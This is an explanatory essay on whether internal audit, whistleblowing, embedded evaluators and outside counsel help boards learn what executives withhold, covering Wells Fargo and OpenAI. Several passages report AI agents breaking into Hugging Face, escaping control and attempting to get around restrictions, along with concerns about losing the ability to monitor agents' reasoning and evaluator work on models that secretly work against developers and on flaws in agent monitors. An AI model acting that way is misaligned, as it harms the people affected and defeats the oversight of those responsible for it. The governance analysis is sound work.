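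Governance writers have mostly looked for lessons in the board and the company's structure rather than in audit. A management scholar writes in Digital Planet's *OpenAI is a nonprofit-corporate hybrid* that having a nonprofit board over a for-profit subsidiary seems to have played a role. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) does list risk oversight among its lessons, along with mission, structure, relations with management and workforce culture. *OpenAI and the Value of Governance* (2023), by the shareholder voting adviser Glass Lewis, warns that the company's unusual form limits how far the lessons apply elsewhere. At the companies Glass Lewis usually covers, directors could take a documented finding to voting shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit had none, so proof may have helped its directors less than it would help most boards.

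Internal audit would therefore probably not have kept Altman out once the revolt began. It might have made the dismissal unnecessary, or at least less sudden, because directors need much less power to take small steps than to remove a popular chief executive. If they had received a finding about the safety approvals in early 2023, they could have required written proof of every later approval. They could also have told Altman to give up the fund. Employees would have been very unlikely to threaten to resign over either demand. If Altman had refused, the directors would have had a specific, easily explained reason for going further.

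The new board took small steps of this kind in March 2024, with Altman still in charge. It strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy, created more board committees and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. OpenAI's list of improvements did not include internal audit.

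## Does internal audit improve what boards know at other companies?

OpenAI is a poor test of internal audit, because outsiders don't know whether the company had any in 2023. Many banks and listed companies do have it, and accounting researchers have compared those with strong audit teams to those with weak ones. Schuett cites work that links internal audit to better financial performance, stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. The main studies mostly agree, but they measured outcomes that should improve if somebody is checking on management, and none of them compared board papers with the records behind them.

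### Profits and disclosed weaknesses

Companies have some freedom in how they report profit. Managers can, for example, record a sale early or delay recognising a bad debt. Accountants call this earnings management. In *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management*, Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009) looked for two signs of it. The first was abnormal accruals. Accruals are the gap between a company's reported profit and the cash it took in, and the abnormal part is what a statistical model of the business can't explain. The second was a profit that exactly met or barely beat stock analysts' forecasts, which tends to happen when managers adjust the figures to reach a target.

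Prawitt and his co-authors scored each audit team on six qualities, based on the guidance external auditors use to judge a client's internal audit. Companies with better teams showed less earnings management, as measured by unusual accruals and narrowly beaten forecasts. Both measures are indirect, though, since an honest company can show either one.

Later researchers have been less sure. Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, wrote that the evidence for a benefit was weaker than intuition would suggest, and gave the 2009 study as an example. They argue that internal audit helps little unless auditors are both competent enough to find problems and independent enough to report them. *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, a study of Malaysian companies, initially found that companies with better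 internal audit had more abnormal accruals.

Lin and colleagues (2011) instead looked at disclosures of "material weaknesses", meaning flaws in a company's financial reporting controls that could let a serious error in the accounts go unnoticed. Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess these controls and disclose any material weaknesses. Among 214 companies, those with better-educated internal auditors disclosed fewer weaknesses. So did those whose auditors built quality checks into their fieldwork, audited financial reporting, and followed up on earlier problems. But companies disclosed more weaknesses if their internal auditors graded each audit or worked closely with the external auditors.

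Lin and colleagues think the first group of practices prevents weaknesses and the second helps companies find them. This is plausible, and they cite the timing of the work as support. But almost any result could be explained this way, because a company that discloses few weaknesses may have few or may have failed to look for them. Directors who set up internal audit will face the same ambiguity in their board papers, where the number of reported problems may well rise in the first year even if the company is getting safer.

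### Misconduct by executives

*Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2013) is the study most relevant to a board that doubts its chief executive. It was a dissertation, later published as a journal article in 2015. Ege examined whether companies with better internal audit had fewer executives caught in serious misconduct. He counted official actions alleging fraud, bribery or other intentional misconduct, and investor class actions that settled. His sample had 1,398 company-years from 617 American companies between 2000 and 2009, and 138 of those company-years involved misconduct.

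Ege measured audit quality using answers to a survey by the Institute of Internal Auditors, which companies fill in to compare their audit teams with others. Each team could score from zero to six. A team scored higher if its members had more experience, training and professional certificates, if it was large for its industry, and if it reported to the audit committee. The last point went to teams that the company did not use as a training ground for future managers, on the theory that auditors will be lenient with managers they hope to work for soon.

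Companies with higher scores had less misconduct, even after Ege allowed for the quality of their boards, audit committees and external auditors. In his dissertation, raising the score by one standard deviation (about 1.3 points) lowers the chance of misconduct in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, from 1.6%. In his executive summary for the Institute of Internal Auditors, the drop is 2.3 percentage points, from 9.9%. Both figures are consistent with the same regression. The dissertation's figure is for a hypothetical company that is average in every respect and so has a low risk of misconduct, while the summary's is an average across the real companies, some of which had a much higher risk. Either way, the chance of misconduct falls by roughly a quarter to a third.

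When Ege split quality into competence and objectivity, only competence was linked to less misconduct. This seems to go against the usual advice to boards, which is mostly about the auditor's independence, but Ege warns readers not to conclude that objectivity makes no difference. Audit teams already reported to the audit committee in 87% of his company-years, so he had few without that arrangement for comparison. He also tested whether competence and objectivity reinforce each other, as Abbott and colleagues later argued, and found no sign of it.

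Companies that care about good governance may choose both better auditors and more honest executives, so the auditors themselves might not reduce misconduct at all. Ege tried to address this with an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the quality of a company's auditors but has no other connection with misconduct. He first used the average quality of audit teams at other companies in the same industry, and the link between audit quality and misconduct was no longer statistically significant. He also tried a listing on the New York Stock Exchange, but it didn't predict audit quality. He had doubts about both variables from the start, so the failure doesn't count heavily against his result, but it leaves open whether better auditors caused the better behaviour.

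Two other comparisons by Ege add a little evidence. Companies that answered the survey had slightly more accounting misconduct than similar companies that did not, in 2.9% of years against 1.7%, so he wasn't studying an unusually clean group. He also found that after companies' misconduct came to light, they hired more experienced and better-certified internal auditors. This shows that directors thought internal audit would help, or wanted to appear to be responding. Sometimes the authorities require companies to strengthen internal audit. Ege mentions that Amgen, a drug maker, agreed to set up an internal audit programme for compliance after it had illegally marketed two drugs.

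Ege could only count misconduct that became public. If good auditors help a company deal with wrongdoing quietly, before any regulator hears of it, the company will appear to have had less misconduct than it did. This might still benefit the board, since correcting problems quietly inside the company is part of internal audit's job, but not if the auditors helped to hide the problem. Ege notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has brought cases in which internal auditors were implicated in management's misconduct.

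### Risk as managers see it

Comparing units within a single company is one way to address the worry about better-run companies, because the units share the company's culture. Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2020), in *Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?*, matched audited business units with similar unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units reported a greater fall in risk and a greater rise in performance than managers of the unaudited units.

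The risk ratings are a weak measure because they came from the managers who ran the units. A manager who has just spent weeks answering an auditor's questions and fixing the problems she found has good reason to feel that risk has fallen. Auditors also don't pick units at random. If they choose units where risk is unusually high, it may fall afterwards without their help, although carefully matching units should remove some of this effect.

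Carcello and colleagues also found that risk fell further at companies that use internal audit as a training ground for managers, a practice that lowers a team's score by a point in Ege's study. Both could be partly right, because ambitious recruits may be better at the job and get on better with the managers they audit, who are then more likely to take their advice, but may also be slower to accuse an executive of misleading the board. A board that wants internal audit to report such executives should probably not be reassured by managers' ratings. In Ege's data, though, using internal audit as a training ground did not on its own make a detectable difference to misconduct.

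### From accounts to safety

The comparisons between companies use fairly objective outcomes but can't rule out that good companies simply have good auditors. Carcello and colleagues largely avoid that problem but rely on opinions. Together, the findings make it more likely than not that competent internal auditors do some good. They are much weaker evidence that directors get the truth about safety, since nearly all the outcomes are financial or matters of perception.

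Ege's results for misconduct outside accounting, such as bribery, come closest to the kind of problem a board might have with a safety report. The link was weaker there. The overall quality score still predicted less misconduct, but none of the separate qualities did.

Auditors' skills may not carry over to AI companies, either. Of the six qualities Ege measured, the only one that predicted less misconduct by itself was the share of auditors with a professional certificate in internal auditing, public accounting or fraud examination. Somebody with such a certificate can recognize a suspicious invoice, but that skill is little help in judging a test of an AI model's dangerous biological knowledge. A trained auditor's habit of checking the records should still be useful in any industry.

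A direct test would need board papers from many companies, the records they were based on, and a judgement about what the directors should have been told. Few companies would let a researcher see those papers and records, and those that did would probably have the least to hide.

### Orders to drop a finding

Even a competent auditor helps the board only if her findings reach it. *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015) is a book-length report on what happens when executives try to block those findings. Patricia Miller, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, and Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor at the University of Wisconsin, wrote it using interviews, a focus group and a survey of chief audit executives in North America, 494 of them according to FM magazine (2015). Miller defines political pressure as leaders using their authority to manipulate internal audit or its reports,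 for personal benefit or to protect the organisation.

Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* reports that 54.7% of respondents had been told at least once to omit or change an important finding. Executives had told 49.0% to stay away from high-risk areas, and 31.5% had been sent to audit low-risk areas so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody. Some of the pressure was open, including threats of dismissal and violence, and some came as cuts to staff and budgets.

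These answers cover whole careers. If the typical respondent had been in the job for 15 years and faced the same risk every year, a 55% chance of at least one such order would mean a chance of about 5% in any one year. The risk surely isn't spread evenly, though, and an executive is most likely to pressure the auditor in a year with something to hide. The question also did not separate auditors who gave in from those who refused, and an order to modify a finding may occasionally have been a fair correction. Richard Chambers, then head of the Institute of Internal Auditors, told the Journal of Accountancy that he would not call such pressure commonplace but that it was "not that uncommon, either".

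A second survey from the same year was far larger. The IIA's *Ethics and Pressure* reports that 14,518 people in 166 countries took part, from junior staff to heads of audit. The question was also stricter, covering only findings that the auditor believed to be valid. CFO reported that 23% said somebody had directed them to suppress or significantly change such a finding, and another 11% preferred not to answer.

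Junior internal auditors may face just as much ethical pressure as chief audit executives but be more afraid to admit it. Accounting Today's *Internal auditors confront ethical pressures* reports that 29% of chiefs and 20% of staff said they had felt pressure, but 14% of staff declined to answer, compared with 5% of chiefs. If everyone who declined had felt pressure, the total would be 34% for both groups.

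The source of the pressure matters to a board. According to Barclay Simpson's *Are internal auditors under pressure to suppress findings?*, a recruitment firm's summary of the survey, chief audit executives most often named the chief executive (38%), while ordinary audit staff most often named their own department (44%). Some of those staff may have had a cautious supervisor who thought the evidence was thin. Still, an audit team can soften a finding before the chief audit executive sees it, much as managers soften bad news when they pass it up.

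Rittenberg told the Journal of Accountancy that ineffective audit committees were also sometimes at fault, and that some auditors felt pressure to keep a finding from certain people so that those people could later deny knowing about it. Delaware law gives directors some reason to prefer not being told, because it treats directors who ignore a warning more harshly than those who never saw one.

### Does a direct line to the board protect the auditor?

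The standard remedy for pressure from management is to have the chief audit executive report to the audit committee. Ege's 87% figure suggests that most formally do already. But he quotes a member of one company's audit committee who said that the head of internal audit "technically" reported to the committee's chair, but "in reality, he reports to the CEO." The chief executive sees the auditor every day and can affect her next job, while the committee may meet her four times a year.

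The direct line to the audit committee may discourage internal auditors from reporting high risks, which is the reverse of what it is meant to do. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, ran an experiment in which 172 experienced internal auditors judged how likely fraud was at a company. Some were to report their assessment to management and others to the audit committee. Auditors who had to report a high risk felt more personally threatened if the report was going to the committee, and they rated the risk lower than those who reported to management.

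A likely explanation is that a manager can treat a high rating as a warning and act on it quietly, while the same rating sent to the audit committee is close to an accusation against the manager, with whom the auditor must keep working. Norman and colleagues also tested a technical fix, in which auditors break the risk of fraud into parts and assess each separately, but it did not bring the expected benefits either.

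The auditors in the experiment judged a made-up case that couldn't affect their careers, and they gave a rating rather than reporting a fact. An auditor can much more easily shade a rating from "high" to "moderate" than change 14 releases to 12. So the result is probably a better guide to how auditors handle matters of judgement than to how they report a mismatch between a board paper and the logs. It doesn't justify having auditors report only to management, who could then withhold findings from the board. But it does suggest that directors should make bad news from the auditor routine. If she gives them a rating on every major decision, a high one looks less like a personal attack.

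### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had a big internal audit department and an audit committee, both under federal supervision, but its directors did not know how many employees were cheating. For years, staff in its branch network, the Community Bank, had opened accounts that customers had not asked for, because they could not otherwise meet their sales targets. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle with two federal regulators and Los Angeles. By then it had dismissed about 5,300 people for such practices over roughly five years.

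The fullest account of what the board heard is the investigation report that the bank's independent directors published in April 2017. These directors were partly investigating themselves and had an interest in showing that others had kept them uninformed. According to their report, management did not present sales practices to the board as a noteworthy risk until 2014, after the Los Angeles Times had written about them. In May 2015 the board's risk committee heard that the bank had dismissed 230 people. Directors thought this was the total, but it was only part of it, and they learned of the 5,300 through the settlements. The report blames Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank, and that division's risk officer for keeping the number from them.

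Tracing from records to a board paper should catch a false impression of this kind. The personnel department had a record of each dismissal. An auditor who counted these records and compared the total with the figure given to the risk committee would have seen the gap in a day or two, with no special knowledge of banking.

The auditors also knew about the problem. According to the directors' report, the bank's internal investigators sent a memo in 2004 to the then chief auditor, among others, warning that cases of employees gaming their sales targets had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. In later years internal audit examined how the bank detected and punished such employees and generally concluded that these controls worked, but it did not try to find out why so many people were breaking the rules.

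The auditors may have been right in the narrow sense that the control was catching cheats, since the bank was dismissing a thousand employees a year. But the directors needed to know that the bank was leading a thousand employees a year to cheat, and they would not have learned this from an audit of the detection process unless somebody asked what the numbers meant. An AI company could make the same mistake if its auditor confirmed that monitoring had caught 300 attempts by AI agents to get around their restrictions and rated the monitoring "satisfactory" without asking what those attempts meant.

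The bank's structure made things harder because its divisions were very independent and the risk officer who should have challenged Tolstedt worked for her. In the three lines model, the Community Bank's second line was weak, so internal audit, the third line, was the board's best remaining chance to hear the truth from inside the company.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, thought the auditors were personally at fault. In January 2020 it brought charges against David Julian, the former chief auditor, Paul McLinko, who had led audits of the Community Bank, and several executives. Both auditors contested the charges in a long administrative hearing. In January 2025 the Comptroller ordered Julian to pay $7 million and McLinko to pay $1.5 million. Federal appeals courts can review such orders, so the amounts the two men finally paid may differ.

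The penalties give a chief auditor at a bank a strong reason to speak up, because staying silent can now do her more harm than angering the chief executive. But they came more than eight years after the scandal broke, too late to help the board that needed the information. The case also can't show how often internal audit fails. Wells Fargo is famous because its checks did not work, but when an auditor gets a misleading figure corrected before a board meeting, there is no scandal to study.

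### Will a chief executive tell a strict board less?

An internal auditor adds to what management tells the board, but her presence may also change what management chooses to tell it. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira model the underlying problem in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). In their model, directors both advise the chief executive and monitor him. He knows things about the company that they don't. If he shares them, he gets better advice, but the directors are also better able to overrule him, and he likes to be in control. The stricter the board, the more he risks by being open. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders may sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management, because he will tell it more.

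This example is much simpler than the original model and uses invented numbers. A chief executive has learned that a product has a worrying flaw. Good advice from an informed board is worth 2 to him, and losing control of the decision would be a loss of 10. If the directors don't know about the flaw, there is a 10% chance that they will take the decision out of his hands for other reasons. A strict board that knows about the flaw will do so 40% of the time. Telling a strict board therefore adds an expected loss of (0.4 − 0.1) × 10 = 3, which is more than the advice is worth, so he keeps quiet. A friendly board that knows will do so only 25% of the time. Telling it adds an expected loss of 1.5, which is less than the advice is worth, so he speaks.

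If the company also has an auditor with a 50% chance of finding and reporting the flaw, the chief executive's choice matters only in the other half of cases, because the directors learn of the flaw from her report whatever he decides. This halves both the expected benefit of the board's advice and the expected loss of control. With the strict board, they fall to 1 and 1.5, so he still keeps quiet. The board is better off because it now learns of the flaw half the time instead of never, but the chief executive is no more candid than before.

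He becomes more candid only if getting caught costs him something extra. More generally, let *q* be the chance that the auditor finds the flaw, *a* the value of advice, *c* the cost of losing control, *d* the amount by which knowing about the flaw raises the chance that the board steps in, and *s* the penalty for having concealed it. He will tell the board if

(1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *s* > (1 − *q*) × *d* × *c*.

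With a penalty of 2, such as a lost bonus, the left side for the strict board is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, which exceeds the right side, still 1.5. He now tells the directors himself, so they always learn of the flaw. Without a penalty, *q* cancels out and the auditor has no effect on his honesty, however good she is.

An auditor can also leave a board knowing less than it did without her. Suppose the friendly board, which used to hear everything, gains confidence from her support and starts stepping in 40% of the time. If there is still no penalty for concealment, the chief executive stops disclosing flaws, and the directors learn of them half as often as before.

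This danger is greatest for information that leaves no record. An auditor has almost no chance of discovering a chief executive's private doubts about a product, or a plan he has mentioned to nobody, so the executive would hardly ever be penalized for concealing them. If internal audit makes the board stricter, he has more reason to keep such things to himself. The board could end up with very reliable reports on launches and test results but not hear about early worries until they have become documented problems.

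The model shouldn't be taken too literally. It assumes that the chief executive values the directors' advice, and one who thinks part-time directors have little to teach him won't tell even a friendly board much. OpenAI's board of 2022 was friendly to Altman, by Sutskever's account, but heard nothing about ChatGPT before its release. An executive may also be open because he is honest, or because he expects the facts to come out anyway. The model is most useful for explaining why directors can't assume that an executive will stay as open with them if they check on him more closely.

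It also suggests how a board could use an auditor and lose less of the chief executive's openness. The directors could respond mildly when he brings them bad news early, perhaps by leaving the decision with him whenever the risk allows it, and severely when the auditor finds that he held the same news back. The obvious way to do this is through his pay, which works only if the auditor can establish from records when he knew. Wells Fargo's directors eventually did something like this, taking back tens of millions of dollars in pay from Tolstedt and the chief executive, John Stumpf. By then the scandal was public, so the penalty could no longer persuade either of them to tell the board sooner.

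## How else can a board learn what management leaves out?

Internal auditors can easily miss events that nobody recorded and worries that staff have mentioned only to friends. Directors can also talk to staff themselves, receive reports from whistleblowers, read the findings of outside evaluators, or hire a law firm to investigate. The table compares these four channels with internal audit, as companies usually set them up.

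| Channel | Who controls what reaches the board | Routine, or only after trouble? | What it can see | What its sources risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact with staff | The employee, and any manager who arranges or attends the meeting | Either, but often by chance | What one person knows, including private conversations | Managers' anger or dismissal, since the employee is easy to identify |
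| Whistleblowing | Whoever runs the reporting channel | After somebody notices a problem | Unrecorded or concealed events close to the whistleblower's own work | Retaliation, if colleagues work out who it was |
| Outside evaluators | Management, through access and redactions, and the evaluators themselves | Increasingly routine, but in short projects | Models, safeguards and safety tests | For evaluators, future access; for staff who talk to them, possibly their jobs |
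| Outside counsel | The directors who hire the firm and set its questions | Almost always after trouble | Emails, records and interviews across the company | Discipline, because the lawyers act for the company |
| Internal audit | The chief audit executive, after hearing management's response | Routine | Records and controls across the company | For the auditor, her budget and career |

### Conversations with staff

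Employees can tell directors things that aren't in any record, such as what the chief executive said in a private meeting. In 2023 Sutskever and Murati gave OpenAI's non-executive directors much of their evidence about Altman. But a director hears mainly from people who already know her, or who are confident or angry enough to approach her, and she can't easily tell whether their view is typical. If she can't check what they tell her, she is just relying on a different executive.

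The employee takes a risk too. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* covers the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety research at OpenAI until 2024. He said human resources gave him a formal warning after he told the board that the company protected its secrets badly, and that OpenAI later told him this was a reason for his dismissal. The company also accused him of sharing a document containing sensitive information, which he denies.

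A board could make it safer for staff to talk to directors by making these conversations routine. If the non-executive directors met eight randomly chosen safety staff every quarter, with no managers in the room, attending would not suggest that somebody had complained. But if the meetings made the board stricter, the chief executive might tell the directors less, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts.

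### Whistleblowing under California's SB 53

In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter complaining that people who wanted to speak up about AI had no whistleblower protection. According to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, they did not believe that companies' own governance could overcome the financial incentive to avoid oversight. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gives some would-be whistleblowers a legal route to the board.

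The act requires large AI developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. A developer is large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The channel is for "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by a loss of control over a model. An engineer in another department who happens to discover a problem may have no right to use the channel.

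A covered employee can report information that she believes in good faith points to either of two problems. The first is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, roughly a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The second is a violation of the act. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, so this could include the two unreviewed releases in the worked example. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework and does not limit this to public statements, so an employee could arguably use the channel to report a misleading board paper.

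The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the act does not require the developer to share the disclosure with that person, but the others must still receive it. For example, if an employee accused the chief executive of hiding test results, the company could withhold the report from the chief executive but not from the rest of the board.

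Quarterly reporting can be too slow for an AI developer's board. Suppose an employee reports a problem 14 days before a release, and the company passes such reports to its directors only once every 91 days. If her report is equally likely to fall at any point in that cycle, the chance that the directors see it before the release is 14/91, or about 15%. A board that wants to act on such warnings in time needs a rule that urgent ones go to a named director at once.

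The act also leaves the company to decide who runs the channel. If the general counsel's staff receive the reports and one accuses the chief executive, the investigators' boss may work for the person they are investigating. Anonymous reports can also be easy to trace. If six people attended the meeting a report describes, a manager with no other clues has a one in six chance of guessing who wrote it, and much better odds if only one of them had argued against the release.

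Covered employees have some protection from retaliation when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An employee who sues must show that her report contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. Outside evaluators are not on the list of people she can safely report to, and that omission matters more now that OpenAI has dismissed three researchers in a dispute over outside contacts.

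### OpenAI's dismissals in autumn 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI until about the end of September 2026. In July, a large group of the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI let two nonprofits investigate: METR, which assesses the risk that people lose control of AI, and Redwood Research. Korbak was their technical point of contact, and Balesni also worked on the company's investigation.

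The fullest account of the dismissals is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the internal design of OpenAI's latest model, Astra. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had used disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three researchers. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and the researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

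Korbak and Balesni both say OpenAI told them it dismissed them for their contact with outsiders. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak wrote that OpenAI dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes, he added that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. OpenAI told Wang it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported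 it immediately.

OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on sensitive information. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which OpenAI's research leaders denied that the company had ever dismissed anybody for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, the messaging app, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

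The day before that statement, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models, and to protect open discussion between its safety researchers and others. They also wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Balesni says he had earlier talked to a board member about a proposal that AI companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. So at least one director seems to have heard about the issue directly from staff before the dismissals.

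Both sides could be right about most of the facts. A researcher may have had permission to talk to Greenblatt and still have broken a rule by doing it on an unapproved app. Neither side has published evidence that settles whether OpenAI would have dismissed a less outspoken employee for the same conduct. The researchers say they never received a written explanation, and OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private.

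A director who read the letter could find out more than the public can, but would need sources besides management, because the security team that investigated the researchers reports to management. The director could ask for the authorisation that Balesni says he received and Wang's request to remove her email access, and could ask how the company treated other employees who used Signal for work. Internal auditors could collect all of this in a few days. OpenAI's explanation would look weaker if it tolerated Signal elsewhere, and stronger if it had punished similar conduct by people with no history of raising concerns.

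The dismissals may affect what boards hear even if OpenAI was justified. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but employees who don't know which rule the three broke would have reason to be careful. He wants companies to set clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors.

### Evaluators inside the company

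An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to admitting such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. They would address the long-standing problem that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), who add that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

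METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why access matters. METR and Redwood had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Evaluators who trusted the first set would have missed what it left out, like an auditor who tests only the releases listed in a board paper.

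Anthropic's terms for METR are more generous than the other company's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can challenge these publicly without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

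OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR is looking at alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests over six weeks, and Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models during training. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that Altman had promised employee-level access but that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

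Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. Under Apollo's terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These terms protect OpenAI from rumours, but they still let management keep an inconvenient remark out of the report if no record supports it.

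These evaluators can find problems that the company's own staff have missed. METR's *Featured Research* lists a review in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which METR published in October 2026, found more. Few internal auditors could do that work. The Wall Street Journal reported that, according to METR, OpenAI had redacted some of what METR could share from the later exercise.

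METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent of it, which would rule out holding its shares or taking its funding. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, a commercial business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Directors should ask who pays each evaluator and whether it hopes to sell the company anything else.

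An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on the company for access. METR and Redwood changed the emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had influenced their editing and redactions. This disclosure is unusually frank, and other evaluators presumably feel the same pressure.

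This work is mainly for the company and the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises insights to both, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's researchers. Directors can read the published reports, but these are redacted and may appear months after the work. Companies redact to keep secrets from competitors, and that reason doesn't apply to directors, who already have a duty of confidentiality. A board could require evaluators to brief it in person, without management, and to give it the full text along with a list of every redaction and every refusal to confirm a finding.

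Proposals for outside audits have focused on access and publication. In October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, allow assessments to be published promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter in which evaluators ask for control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Homewood and colleagues' reviews of compliance with safety frameworks come closer to what an internal auditor does. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September includes independent evaluation but does not explain how it should work. Until a rule specifies this, companies will keep choosing their own evaluators.

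### Lawyers hired by the board

Outside counsel gives directors more control than any other channel. The board or one of its committees picks the law firm, decides what to ask and receives the answer. The lawyers can search executives' emails and interview anyone who works for the company. Their findings are often legally privileged, so the company can usually keep them from people who sue it. Privilege may encourage directors to ask blunt questions, but it also lets them keep an embarrassing answer secret.

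Employees should be careful about what they tell these lawyers, because the firm represents the company, which can use their answers to discipline them or pass those answers to the authorities. Employees may also have no safe way to volunteer information. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that the WilmerHale review of Altman's dismissal gave staff no confidential way to come forward.

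The larger limitation is that directors must already suspect something before they hire a law firm. Investigations are also slow. Lawyers are best suited to a specific, serious accusation, especially one against a chief executive who could retaliate against an internal auditor.

### Where internal audit fits

Internal audit is the only one of the five channels that routinely starts from the company's records and works out what the directors should have been told. In November 2026, for example, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the company had lost control of its AI in 80 incidents. He may be wrong about many of them, but an auditor with access to the incident records could list the serious ones and check whether and when the board learned of each. A whistleblower would probably know about only a few, and an evaluator on a six-week project about alignment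 tests would have no reason to count them.

Internal auditors can also examine what companies will not show outsiders. Anthropic keeps model architecture from METR, and OpenAI's secrecy about its designs was central to the dismissals. Yet a new architecture may make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. An internal auditor is an employee, so the company can show her the design without sending its secrets outside. If she needs help understanding it, she can borrow a specialist from a part of the company that had no role in the design.

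She can also check the other channels. To test the SB 53 process, she would compare the log of employees' disclosures with what the directors received each quarter, and look for disclosures that somebody had shortened or left out. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had raised concerns with executives about security and testing before some agents escaped. This kind of check could show whether such concerns went beyond the executives, if staff had put them in writing.

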